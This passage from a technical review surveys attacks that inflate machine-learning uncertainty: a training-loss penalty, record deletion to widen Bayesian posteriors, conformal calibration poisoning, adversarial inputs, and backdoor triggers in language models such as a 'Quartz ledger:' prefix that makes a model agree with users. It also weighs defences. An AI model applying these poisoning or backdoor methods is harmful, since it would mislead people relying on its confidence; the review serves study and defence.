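This loss does contain the outcome. It is smallest when the mean is correct and the variance equals the target, so minimizing this single expression fits both.

*Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* (Hafner, Tran and colleagues, 2018) had already described a similar method for a benign purpose, making networks report high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. The method creates such inputs by adding noise to training cases, then pulls the model's output towards a wide Gaussian. This Gaussian is centred on the original case's true label so that the model becomes uncertain but still predicts sensibly. The KL divergence in the loss has the target first, which adds the true noise to the target variance. If an attacker used this loss in the synthetic region, the model would report 4.06 at x = −2.5 instead of 4.

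### Why high variance weakens the mean

Even with the likelihood back in place, the mean is harder to learn where the reported variance is high. The slope of the likelihood loss with respect to the mean is (μ − y)/σ², so the same error produces a smaller correction when σ² is larger. With λ = 1, the correction at x = −2.5 is about 50 times weaker than in a model without inflated variance.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in honest training in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. "Heteroscedastic" means that the noise varies from one input to another. They show that fitting the mean by minimizing the likelihood loss is equivalent to minimizing squared error on a dataset in which cases with high predicted variance appear less often.

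One network that reports a variance with each prediction was trained on a simple sine wave with very little noise. After ten million updates, it still hadn't learned part of the curve, whereas a network trained on squared error fitted the whole curve in a hundred thousand. Where the first network fits badly, it reports a high variance, which reduces the weight of those cases in training, so the fit stays bad. In the worst part of the curve, the lower weight had the same effect as cutting the chance of drawing a given case from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000.

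The network's high variance in that experiment was justified because its errors were large. But the experiment shows that a developer can produce a region of high variance without any penalty or bad intent. On a dataset about the motion of objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the likelihood loss had led the model to neglect the most important cases, in which objects interacted.

Under attack, the penalty keeps the variance high even after the mean improves, so cases in the region never regain their weight. In the synthetic example with λ = 1, a case in the region has about a third of the weight of a case at the noisiest point and about an eightieth of the weight of a case where the noise is lowest. How much harm this does depends on the network. A large one might eventually fit all the cases, while a small one would probably fit the low-noise parts of the curve better.

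Seitzer and colleagues' remedy multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when calculating the gradient. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary likelihood, while β = 1 trains the mean as squared error would. They found that β = 0.5 generally gave the best balance between accuracy and likelihood. An attacker could use the method to protect the mean, but the factor also pulls the variance more strongly back towards its true value. With β = 1 and λ = 1, the variance at x = −2.5 would settle near 2.3 instead of 3.1.

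Some regression models use separate networks for the mean and the variance, but the reported variance still scales the corrections to the mean while the two networks train together. An attacker could avoid this by training both networks without the penalty, then freezing the mean network and retraining only the variance network with the penalty. The predicted means would stay the same, so testing them alone couldn't reveal the change.

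### Noise or ignorance?

A single network of this kind outputs a variance that estimates the noise in the outcomes, or aleatoric uncertainty. The Mirage penalty raises that estimate, so the high variance implies that stays like this patient's are inherently unpredictable, rather than that the training data included too few similar patients.

That difference can affect which data an organisation collects. Hafner and colleagues tested their method on active learning, in which a model helps choose the cases to label next. Their rule favours cases where the uncertainty in the model's predicted mean is large compared with the noise. Suppose this uncertainty and the noise are equal at x = −2.5 in an unaltered model. If an attacker raises the reported noise variance to 4 and changes nothing else, the rule becomes almost four times less likely to select that case. The organisation would then be less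 likely to collect the records that could expose the false noise.

Other systems estimate ignorance by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles*, use a standard formula for such an ensemble:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

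The first part of the total variance estimates noise, and the second measures disagreement between the networks. If four attacked networks predict 4.80, 4.82, 4.85 and 4.87 at x = −2.5, each with a variance of 3.13, their disagreement is only 0.0007, so nearly all of the total comes from the noise estimate. A user who abstains when the total variance is high would withhold this prediction, but would issue it if they looked only at disagreement.

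The attacker doesn't need to alter every member of the ensemble. The formula takes a plain average of the members' variances, so if one network out of four outputs a variance of 4 and the other three output the unaltered 0.062, the total is about 1.05, or 17 times too high.

However, a user who measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree might notice the effect of the attack as printed. That version puts no loss on the mean inside the region, so each network's mean there would depend on its random starting point. The resulting disagreement would look just like the effect of a data shortage, because the mean would in effect have no training data there. Keeping the likelihood removes most of this disagreement.

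The same split applies to classifiers. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) divides an ensemble's uncertainty into the diversity of its members and the average uncertainty of a single model. If a lender trained every member with the Mirage loss and the same target, all the members would give nearly flat probabilities, and the added uncertainty would be almost entirely in the single-model average. The attack's success therefore depends on which measure triggers abstention. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that developers can usually pair any method that produces a set of predictions with any of several such measures, so an attacker needs to know which one the system uses.

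### Training a model to look ignorant

An attacker who wanted to raise disagreement could start from training methods that researchers developed to make honest ensembles safer. Small ensembles sometimes agree by chance on inputs far from their training data, which makes them look certain when they should not be. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues train the members on the usual likelihood loss but subtract a reward for disagreement:

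average member loss − γ × average variance of the members' means

They calculate the reward on inputs drawn evenly from the whole input space, and γ sets its weight. They recommend the largest γ that doesn't worsen predictions on held-out data.

In a test on a one-dimensional curve with four small networks, γ = 3 gave high uncertainty where there were no data and suitable certainty elsewhere. With γ = 10, uncertainty was too high everywhere, but the ensemble's average prediction was still highly accurate near the training data. The researchers present the second result as a badly chosen setting, but an inflation attack needs the same combination of high uncertainty and accurate predictions. To target one group, an attacker would calculate the reward only on inputs from that group.

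The average can stay accurate because the members' errors cancel. Suppose one network predicts 1 too high at x = −2.5 and another 1 too low. Their average is correct, and the variance between their predictions is 1. Each network's likelihood loss is lowest when it predicts a variance of 1.06, the noise variance plus its squared error, so the total variance rises to 2.06. This leaves more evidence than the Mirage penalty does, because anyone who could query the two networks separately would find that both were wrong.

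Jain and colleagues also compared their method with an older one, negative correlation learning, which discourages the ensemble's members from making the same errors. Its penalty equals the variance of the members' means multiplied by minus the number of members, so it too rewards disagreement, and does so on the training data. A developer could therefore have an ordinary reason to include such a term, though not to apply it only to one group of customers.

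Hafner and colleagues' method has a version for Bayesian neural networks, which have a distribution over some of their parameters instead of a single value for each. Its loss pulls the distribution of the predicted mean towards a wide Gaussian and leaves the noise estimate as a separate output. A single network can therefore learn to report uncertainty due to lack of knowledge rather than noise in the data. Both research teams wanted higher uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and neither tested whether its loss could limit the increase to a group of inputs that the model already predicted well.

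Attackers can also produce this kind of uncertainty without changing the training loss. Tampered data can widen a Bayesian model's posterior. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes changes to input images that raise a Bayesian classifier's uncertainty, and reports further tests on ensembles. Ledda and colleagues altered inputs to make ensembles look more certain instead.

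## Can tampered data inflate uncertainty when the training is honest?

Tampered data can inflate uncertainty even when the training is honest, because a Bayesian model's uncertainty depends on the records it is fitted to. If someone removes the records that made an estimate precise, the posterior will be wide. The analyst can then fit the model correctly, with no penalty on the reported variance, and still report far more uncertainty than the full data would support.

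### Choosing what to delete

Carreau and colleagues give each record a whole-number weight. A weight of 0 deletes the record, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 makes it appear twice. If w_i is the weight of record i and θ stands for the model's parameters, the analyst's posterior becomes

posterior_w(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp[Σ w_i × log-likelihood_i(θ)]

where log-likelihood_i measures how well the values in θ explain record i. The attacker specifies the posterior they want the analyst to reach and looks for the weights that minimize

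KL(target posterior ‖ posterior_w)

The search keeps the tampering small enough to escape notice by limiting deletions and extra copies to a combined budget B and letting no record appear more than L times.

Trying every combination is hopeless, since there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 25 records out of 100. The attacker follows the gradient instead. Its entry for record i is

average log-likelihood_i under the current posterior − average log-likelihood_i under the target

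If the entry is positive, the record fits the current posterior better than it fits the target, so the attacker lowers its weight. If it is negative, the attacker adds a copy. Both averages can be estimated from random samples, so the method works even when the posterior has no formula. The objective is also convex if the weights may be fractions, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The attacker then has to round the weights to whole numbers, and Carreau and colleagues found that rounding noticeably weakens the attack at large budgets.

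The gradient becomes very simple when the attacker wants only a wider posterior. For a straight line through the origin with known noise variance σ², and a target with the same mean as the current posterior, the entry for a record with input x works out as

x² × (target variance − current variance) / (2σ²)

Every entry is positive, so copying a record never helps here, and the records to delete first are those with the largest |x|. The outcomes don't appear in the formula.

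Carreau and colleagues' experiment fits this pattern. They simulated 100 records with one predictor, a true slope of 0.3 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the full data, the posterior standard deviation of the slope was 0.048. The attacker wanted to make it ten times larger, but 25 changes only doubled it and 40 changes nearly tripled it. Many of the changes deleted records with the most extreme inputs, and deleting such records alone would have almost the same effect as the attack. If the predictor follows a bell curve, deleting the most extreme quarter of the records multiplies the standard deviation by about 1.9, and deleting the most extreme 40 per cent multiplies it by about 2.8.

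### Ten records

To see where the extra uncertainty ends up, suppose the outcome is a slope times x plus noise with a known variance of 1. The prior is flat, so the estimate of the slope depends only on the data, and the slope's posterior variance is 1/Σx². Eight records have |x| = 1 and two have |x| = 3.

The squares sum to 8 + 18 = 26, which gives the slope a standard deviation of 0.196. If the attacker deletes the two records at |x| = 3, a fifth of the data, the sum falls to 8 and the standard deviation rises by a factor of 1.8, to 0.354. This deletion removes more than two thirds of the information about the slope.

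Deleting the two records may change the estimated slope. The slope changes by the sum of x times the residual (the record's distance from the fitted line) over the deleted records, divided by 8. It stays the same if both records lie on the line, or if one record is at 3, the other is at −3, and both lie equally far above the line. In a larger dataset, an attacker can look for extreme records whose effects on the slope cancel in this way.

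An informative prior weakens the attack because the attacker cannot delete its contribution to the precision. If the prior contributed 10 in the same units, the total precision would fall from 36 to 18, and the standard deviation would grow by a factor of only about 1.4.

The variance of a prediction at a new input x is the noise plus the uncertainty from the slope, or 1 + x²/Σx².

| New input x | Predictive variance, all ten records | After the two deletions | Increase |
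|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 8% |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2.13 | 58% |
| 10 | 4.85 | 13.50 | 179% |

The attack barely affects ordinary cases, where noise accounts for nearly all of the variance. It matters at extreme inputs, equally on both sides of zero. An attacker who wanted the system to withhold predictions for x between 2 and 3 would also make it withhold them for all x above 3 or below −2.

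Adding predictors doesn't remove this restriction. In a linear regression with constant noise, the predictive variance is a quadratic function of the inputs, so the cases below any abstention threshold form a single ellipse (or its equivalent in more dimensions) around the centre of the data. Deletions can shrink, stretch or tilt the ellipse, but they can't create an isolated region of high uncertainty inside it, which is what Mirage did for one small group of loan applicants.

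If the analyst has to estimate the noise variance too, the attacker can also inflate that estimate by copying records that lie far from the fitted line. This raises the predictive variance of every case, so it affects more people but is even less selective.

A more flexible model would give the attacker finer control. For example, the model of zinc along the river Meuse includes a spatial effect estimated from nearby sites. Deleting all the sites on one stretch of the river would raise the uncertainty mainly on that stretch. This is plausible, but no experiment supports it yet. Both research teams demonstrated their variance attacks only on simulated linear regressions.

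### Widening the posterior without moving it

The KL objective forces the attacker to specify the entire target posterior, including features they don't care about. Naveiro and colleagues replace it with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of distance between distributions. With a suitable choice of what to compare, it reduces to

Σ_j (average of h_j under posterior_w − target_j)²

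Each h_j is a quantity that the attacker wants to control. Setting h equal to the slope, for instance, controls its posterior mean. The gradient for record i is

2 × Σ_j error_j × covariance(h_j, log-likelihood_i)

where error_j is the current average minus the target, and the covariance is taken over the current posterior. If the average is too high, the attacker removes records that pull it up and copies records that pull it down.

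To inflate the variance of a slope β around its original mean m, the attacker needs two such quantities. The first is β itself, with m as its target. β² doesn't work as the second, because its average equals the variance plus the squared mean, so the attack can raise it just by moving the mean.

In the experiment, the posterior for β had a mean of about 2 and a variance of 0.014. The target variance was 0.5, so the average of β² had to rise from about 4.01 to 4.50. Moving the mean from 2 to 2.11 adds about 0.45 without widening the posterior, and reduces the objective by 94 per cent. The search made this shift in its first step and then stalled. At every budget, the variance ended at or below its original value.

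Centring the second moment, as (β − m)², solves this. A shift of 0.11 in the mean then contributes only 0.012, so the attack has to widen the posterior to make progress.

With this correction, the attack worked. The dataset had 200 records and two predictors with a correlation of 0.8, and the attack could make up to 100 changes. Three search methods that recalculated the gradient as they went raised the variance from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, while the mean stayed within about 0.15 of its original value. A method that ranked the records only once inflated the variance far less and also shifted the mean.

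The 16- to 20-fold increase in variance raised the standard deviation from 0.12 to about 0.5. If the mean stays at 2, the 95 per cent interval widens from roughly 1.8–2.2 to 1–3, and an analyst would still conclude that the effect is positive. The attack would matter more if a decision depended on the size of the effect, or if the effect were weaker, like the one in the Meuse study. The budget was also half the dataset, which Naveiro and colleagues call deliberately large.

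### Why correlated predictors help

When two predictors are correlated, their effects are hard to separate, so the posterior of each coefficient is wide even without tampering. Naveiro and colleagues repeated the attack at several levels of correlation. Before the attack, the posterior variance was 0.0057 at a correlation of 0.2 and 0.0515 at 0.95. At a budget of 80, the attack multiplied the variance by about nine in every case.

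The final variances nevertheless differed greatly. With 100 changes, the attack raised the variance to 0.08 when the correlation was 0.2 and to 0.31 when it was 0.8. At a correlation of 0.95, it reached the target variance of 0.5 with 90 changes. Higher correlation therefore gives the attacker a better starting point without making the attack stronger.

It also determines which predictions become more uncertain. The posterior widened along a ridge on which one coefficient rises as the other falls. At a budget of 80, the variance of the coefficient that the attacker targeted reached 0.13, and the variance of the other reached 0.11. When the two predictors are equal, the errors in the coefficients largely cancel. If the correlation between the coefficients were −0.9, their uncertainty would add 0.02 to the predictive variance at (1, 1) but 0.46 at (1, −1).

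If the predictors were income and spending, the tampering would inflate uncertainty for people with high incomes and low spending, or the reverse. A case officer would probably expect a model to be less certain about such unusual combinations, which makes the inflation harder to notice.

### Sets of answers that grow

Some systems express uncertainty as a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction is a method that turns any classifier into such a system and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For a coverage of 90 per cent, the most common version works like this:

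1. The developer trains a classifier.
2. The developer runs it on separate labelled cases, the calibration set, and records the probability it gives to each true class.
3. The developer sets a threshold that about 10 per cent of these probabilities fall below.
4. For a new case, the system outputs every class whose probability reaches the threshold.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same source, meaning that shuffling them together would make no difference. Users can treat a set with one class as a firm answer and refer the case when the set has several.

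An attacker inflates the sets by lowering the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.30 and a classifier, given a scan, assigns probabilities of 0.80 to a cyst, 0.12 to a benign tumour and 0.08 to a malignant one. The set contains only the cyst. If the attacker lowers the threshold to 0.05, the set contains all three diagnoses, although the cyst is still the most probable.

False labels in the calibration set can inflate uncertainty even when the training is honest. With 1,000 calibration cases and a coverage of 90 per cent, the threshold is close to the hundredth-lowest probability that the model gave to a recorded class. If someone relabels 50 cases so that the recorded class has a probability near zero, the threshold drops to about the fiftieth-lowest of the genuine values. With slightly more than 100 false labels, it drops almost to zero, and nearly every class enters every set. A test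 of whether the sets still contain the right answer at least 90 per cent of the time would not detect this, because larger sets contain it more often.

Poisoned training data can also enlarge the prediction sets. Scholten and Günnemann (2024) explain in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* that the coverage guarantee still holds as long as the calibration and test data remain comparable, because calibration happens after training. But a worse classifier gives less useful probabilities, so it may need larger sets to reach the same coverage.

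Both of these methods affect cases broadly. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a more selective attack, which manipulates the prediction sets of specific examples while keeping the predicted labels correct. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the model. In the paper's scenario, a doctor uses the sets to decide which predictions deserve a closer look. Because the attacker chooses the cases, this is the closest data attack to Mirage, which works through the training loss.

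### Limiting what one record can do

Scholten and Günnemann's defence reduces the influence of each record. If no attack within a stated budget can add a class to a prediction set, the set is protected against inflation, and they call it "size reliable". They call a set "coverage reliable" if no such attack can remove a class from it.

The method assigns each training record to one of many separate groups by a fixed rule based on the record's own content, then trains one classifier on each group. A class's score depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it, so adding or deleting one training record can change at most one vote.

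Scholten and Günnemann divide the calibration data in the same way and build a separate prediction set from each group. The final set contains only the classes that appear in enough of these sets. They call this a majority vote, but the threshold is higher than half. With 22 groups and 90 per cent coverage, a class must appear in at least 18 sets under their formula.

If a wrong class appears in only two of the 22 sets, an attacker has to add it to 16 more to reach the required 18, which means altering at least one record in each of 16 groups. The final set is therefore size reliable against 15 changes. Removing a class is much easier. A class that appears in all 22 sets stays in the final set after four changes but may drop out after five.

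Scholten and Günnemann tested the method on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images for calibration and 9,000 for testing.

| Records the attacker may change | Average set size | Sets with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 calibration records | 0.94 | Over 93% cannot lose a class |
| 15 calibration records | 0.94 | Over 87% cannot gain a class |
| 4 training records | 3.18 | Over 34% cannot lose a class |
| 3 training and 3 calibration records | 3.41 | Over 31% cannot lose a class |

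Protection against calibration poisoning is strong and barely enlarges the prediction sets. An average set size below 1 means that some sets are empty, but coverage was still 90.2 per cent. Protection against training poisoning is weaker, and it makes the sets more than three times as large because each of the 100 classifiers learns from about a hundredth of the training data. This defence against inflated uncertainty therefore adds a good deal of uncertainty itself. The paper also reports that its guarantees in this setting are better against the removal of classes than against their addition, but an attacker who wants to inflate uncertainty would add classes.

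The method needs enough calibration data to fill every group. At 90 per cent coverage, 22 equal groups need at least 198 cases and 40 groups need 360. Training on small groups also reduces accuracy more on harder datasets, such as CIFAR-100. The guarantee covers only a handful of altered records, so it does not protect against an insider who can edit hundreds.

Most other defences protect coverage. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) bounds the worst possible change in the scores and handles altered features and labels in the calibration data. According to Scholten and Günnemann, that approach doesn't account for attackers who insert or delete records, and most earlier work on poisoning certifies only that coverage is preserved. An attacker can inflate the sets without reducing coverage, so that guarantee doesn't prevent inflation.

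Later work has mostly turned to attacks on the inputs of a finished model. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) presents a certified defence that needs only one randomly altered copy of each input. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies how the strength of an attack simulated during calibration affects coverage under a real attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) lists many methods that address altered inputs, and still lists the 2024 method of bounding score changes as one that covers poisoning.

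*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) uses conformal prediction to detect poisoning by checking whether two prediction sets for the same input have no class in common. This is rare unless a planted trigger has changed the model's answer. The test would probably miss inflated uncertainty, because an inflated set still contains the original answer and so overlaps with the uninflated set.

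### Why the model itself can look innocent

The posterior in the ten-record example is correct for the eight records that remain. An honest researcher who had collected only those eight would also report a standard deviation of 0.354. The deletions introduced no bias because the attacker chose them by looking at x alone, so intervals calculated this way would contain the true slope at their stated rate. Reviewing the code or repeating the training would reveal nothing wrong. Even a cryptographic proof of honest training would pass verification unless it also tied the model to the original data.

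The model becomes slightly underconfident if the attacker also uses the outcomes to keep the estimate unchanged. The estimate is then as accurate as one based on all ten records, but the posterior reflects only eight. At x = 3, the average squared error would be 1.35 and the reported variance 2.13. At x = 1, they would be 1.04 and 1.13, a gap that would take very many cases to detect.

Copied records are different because the analyst's model treats each copy as a new, independent observation. The resulting posterior is wrong even for the data in the file.

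### Finding the missing records

The simplest check is to compare the number of records in the analyst's file with an independent count, such as a field team's log. In the example, the file would have eight records instead of ten. The attacker can bring the count back to ten by copying two of the remaining records. The sum of squares is then 10, and the standard deviation is still 1.6 times the original.

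A search for duplicates would find those copies. Carreau and colleagues consider this a weak defence because real datasets often contain genuine duplicates and the attacker can use deletions alone, which are far harder to detect.

Provenance, a documented history of where each record came from and who changed it, provides stronger evidence. When collection ends, the organisation that gathered the data can publish a cryptographic hash of every record, a short code that changes if the record does. An auditor can later compare these codes with the analyst's file and identify which records are missing. This doesn't help if somebody dropped the records before hashing.

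Missing records don't prove tampering, because analysts routinely remove outliers, and records with extreme inputs are the ones a variance attack deletes. A log that marks every exclusion as an "outlier" could therefore reflect careful work or an attack. The auditor can restore the records and refit the model. If the standard deviation falls from 0.354 to 0.196, the exclusions caused the extra uncertainty, and the analyst has to justify them.

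Looking for a suspicious pattern in the deletions is less reliable. In the Meuse study, the attacker deleted 20 sites to move an estimate towards zero. They were spread along the river and included both frequently and rarely flooded land. Only eight were among the 20 that most strongly supported the original finding.

### How few deletions would change the conclusion?

Statisticians can address this question with tests they developed to measure how fragile a finding is. Naveiro and colleagues describe the method of Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2023) and its extension to sampled posteriors by Nguyen and colleagues (2024). The method scores each record by its influence on a result and uses the ranking to estimate how few deletions would overturn the conclusion. To check for vulnerability to inflation, an auditor could estimate how few deletions would double a posterior standard deviation.

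Deleting very few records can be enough to change a decision. Naveiro and colleagues fitted a model to radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota and used it to decide whether a new home in Lake County needed $2,000 of work to reduce its radon. On the full data, the expected health cost of doing nothing was about $2,188, so the work was worthwhile. Deleting seven homes from the data lowered that cost to $1,976 and reversed the decision. All seven were in other counties, but they affected the result for Lake County because the model shares information between counties. An auditor who checked only the Lake County records would therefore have missed the deletions.

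These tests can underestimate the danger because they rank the records only once, on the original posterior. The ranking becomes outdated as deletions change the posterior. On the Meuse data, an attack that used a single ranking did not bring the flooding effect to zero with up to 40 deletions, while methods that updated the gradient brought it close to zero with 20.

The test can also mislead when the data have already been tampered with. Deleting the most damaging pair from the original ten records multiplies the slope's standard deviation by 1.8. Deleting any two of the eight that remain multiplies it by only 1.15, so the tampered dataset looks less sensitive to deletions than the original. The test is most useful to whoever holds the full data. They can run it before releasing the data and keep independent copies of the few records that contribute most of the precision.

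## Can outsiders do it through inputs or hidden triggers?

Outsiders can raise a model's uncertainty by changing its inputs. They can alter an input slightly so that even an untampered model gives a low-confidence prediction, or they can add a hidden trigger that a tampered model has been trained to respond to with low confidence. With Mirage, the uncertainty region is defined by facts about the case, such as an applicant's age and credit score, so the same applicant falls in it every time. An altered input or a trigger lowers confidence only when the applicant's file has been changed, and the original file would still get a prediction with normal confidence.

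Some hidden triggers don't have to be added to the input, because the targeted users supply them themselves. *BadLingual* (2025) describes one such trigger, the language a user writes in, which lets an attacker single out the speakers of that language. The paper is not about uncertainty, but an attacker could combine such a trigger with a training loss that inflates the model's uncertainty.

### Small changes to an input

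In symbols, the underconfidence attack that Ledda and colleagues defined but did not test is

maximize U(x + δ), with the size of δ below a fixed limit

where x is the input, δ is the change and U is the reported uncertainty. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, a later paper from the same group, carries out the attack with entropy as the measure of uncertainty:

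H = −Σ p(class) × log p(class)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten. In a two-class loan model, a prediction with a confidence of 0.94 has an entropy of 0.23, and one with a confidence of 0.60 has an entropy of 0.67.

The attacker minimizes the cross-entropy between an even spread and the model's output, −(1/C) × Σ log p(class), where C is the number of classes. For an image, the search works like this:

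1. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss.
2. Move every pixel a little in the direction that lowers the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved further than the limit allows.
4. Repeat, 150 times in these experiments.

The researchers changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, so the changes are hard to see. The attacker doesn't need to know the right answer for any image.

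This loss does not favor the correct class, so the predicted class can change as the probabilities even out. The 2021 attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* prevents this by lowering confidence only as far as the predicted class stays at least as probable as every other class. An attacker who only wants to flood a review desk doesn't need this constraint, since the system withholds the answer anyway.

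### What adversarial training does

The standard defence against altered inputs is adversarial training. For each training case, the developer searches for the small change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to get the changed case right. The group's later paper argues that this also limits uncertainty attacks. With two classes, entropy is highest exactly where the answer flips, so a model whose answers are hard to flip is also hard to push to maximum entropy.

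The argument is less reassuring than it seems. An attacker who cannot change a model's answer may still be able to lower the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.55. That raises the uncertainty, defined as one minus the confidence, from 0.05 to 0.45, so a system that abstains at an uncertainty of 0.30 would withhold the prediction.

The defence also has a cost. The researchers show that if the true probability of a class is z and the attacker can shift the model's probability by β, the best adversarially trained model reports

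z − β(2z − 1)

If 94 per cent of a group of applicants repay and β is 0.10, the model's confidence is 0.85, so it is underconfident before anyone attacks it. The proof covers only two classes and assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, but the experimental results are consistent with it.

The researchers attacked 15 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, using 8,000 images from each dataset. They measured the entropy span, which is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach for an image. They also measured a signed calibration error, which is positive when accuracy exceeds confidence. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models.

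| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Average entropy span | Underconfidence before attack | Underconfidence after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.71% | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.69% | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Averaged over all 15, underconfidence was 0.19 before the attack and 0.28 after it, so the attack added about half as much underconfidence as the models already had. The ResNet-18 in the first row looks resistant largely because its average confidence on clean images is only about 0.47, which leaves little room to lower it. On ImageNet, average underconfidence roughly doubled under attack, from 0.115 to 0.225.

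The attack affected some images much more than others, which averages don't show. In four of the CIFAR-10 models, most images had an entropy near 0.1 before the attack. Afterwards, some stayed there and others rose to around 1.6, which corresponds to an even spread over five of the ten classes. A system that abstained above an entropy of 1 would abstain on most of the second group. The paper has no undefended model for comparison, so its results show how much inflation is still possible after adversarial training, but not how much the training prevented.

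### Bayesian models

Arce and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker aim at either of two things. One is an average under the model's predictive distribution, which for a classifier can be the list of class probabilities, with an even spread as the target. The other is the whole distribution. The attacker then looks for the input x′ that minimizes

KL(target distribution ‖ predictive distribution at x′)

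They limit the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to all the pixels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes within a limit of 0.5 raised entropy sharply. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that limit is equivalent to shifting each of the 784 pixels by about 5 steps out of 255. The CIFAR-10 attack above allowed up to 1.74 on the same measure, but spread across about four times as many values.

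The experiment on abstention mixed digits with pictures of letters, which a digit classifier should reject. The system kept the cases with the lowest entropy, and the researchers measured its accuracy on those. Without an attack, it kept mostly digits and was usually right. After the attack, accuracy fell sharply at every acceptance rate because entropy no longer separated digits from letters. A companion attack that makes letters look familiar partly caused this drop, but inflating the entropy of digits was easier. The classifier was small, with only two hidden layers of ten neurons.

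Regression was much harder to attack. With 1,000 simulated records, 700 of them for training, the researchers tried to quadruple the predictive variance while keeping the mean unchanged, and concluded that such attacks are unlikely to work. They are difficult because nearly all of the variance comes from noise, which doesn't depend on the input in this model. The noise variance is 1 and the two predictors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, so the predictive variance at a distance r from the centre of the data is about 1 + r²/700. To raise it to 4, an attacker would have to move the case about 46 standard deviations from the centre.

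Arce and colleagues report more success with ten records, and also with 1,000 records when the predictors had a correlation of about 0.98, though in the second case the mean moved too. If training in that case again used 700 records, the same kind of calculation shows that a change of size 2 can add only about 5 per cent to the variance, which would rarely trigger an abstention.

An outsider's success also depends on what they know. When the attacker had a different data sample and a different prior from the analyst, attempts to raise the variance without changing the mean failed at every size.

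### Hidden triggers in language models

A trigger attack needs a tampered model as well as a doctored input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates this with a small language model that answers correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its accuracy without the phrase is unchanged, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to find the fault.

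Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, built a trigger that raises uncertainty and leaves the answer alone. They took 500 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, put a trigger in half of the resulting 2,000, and fine-tuned the models on

λ × KL(even spread ‖ model's output) + cross-entropy

The first term applies to the questions with a trigger. The second term keeps the model's original answers, right or wrong, because the researchers used those answers as the labels.

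Their formula leaves open whether the cross-entropy also covers the questions with a trigger. If it does, the combined loss is smallest when the probabilities match Mirage's target with ε = 1/(1 + λ). With six options and λ = 4, the original answer gets a probability of 0.33 and each of the others gets 0.13. If the cross-entropy covers only clean questions, nothing in the loss keeps the original answer the most probable, and Mirage has the same weakness at ε = 0.

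The simplest trigger was a short string placed before the word "Answer:". On a fifth dataset, which the models had not seen in fine-tuning, it succeeded on 100 per cent of questions for Qwen2-7B, Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B, and on 97.2 per cent for Yi-34B. Two subtler triggers worked about as well. One replaced "Answer:" with "The answer is", and the other rewrote the prompt in Shakespearean English. Honest users might happen to type "The answer is", so that trigger would inflate uncertainty for people the attacker did not mean to target, and an auditor could find it by chance.

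"Success" here means that uncertainty rose, regardless of how much. One measure counts any rise in entropy, and the other requires the conformal prediction set to gain at least one option. Zeng and colleagues report whichever rate is lower. Going from one option to two therefore counts the same as going from one to six. Still, one extra option is enough to trigger a referral in a system that accepts only single answers.

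The attack also worked in other settings, though less reliably on Mistral-7B. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the success rate fell to 76.8 per cent on Mistral-7B and stayed at 100 per cent on the other models. On biomedical questions with four options, it fell to 57.2 per cent on Mistral-7B and stayed high on the others.

The researchers tried three defences, all on Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on another 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100 per cent. ONION, a filter that deletes words another language model scores as out of place, reduced it to 98 per cent. Removing the 20 per cent of parameters closest to zero reduced it to 76.8 per cent.

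These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment covers only multiple-choice questions, where the probabilities of the answer letters serve as the measure of confidence. The researchers say the experiment is difficult to extend to free text, which has no settled measure of uncertainty.

### Confidence stated in words

Many users of language models never see those probabilities. They ask the model how sure it is and get a reply such as "80%". Attackers are less restricted here, because they can lower a stated percentage to any level without making another answer more probable.

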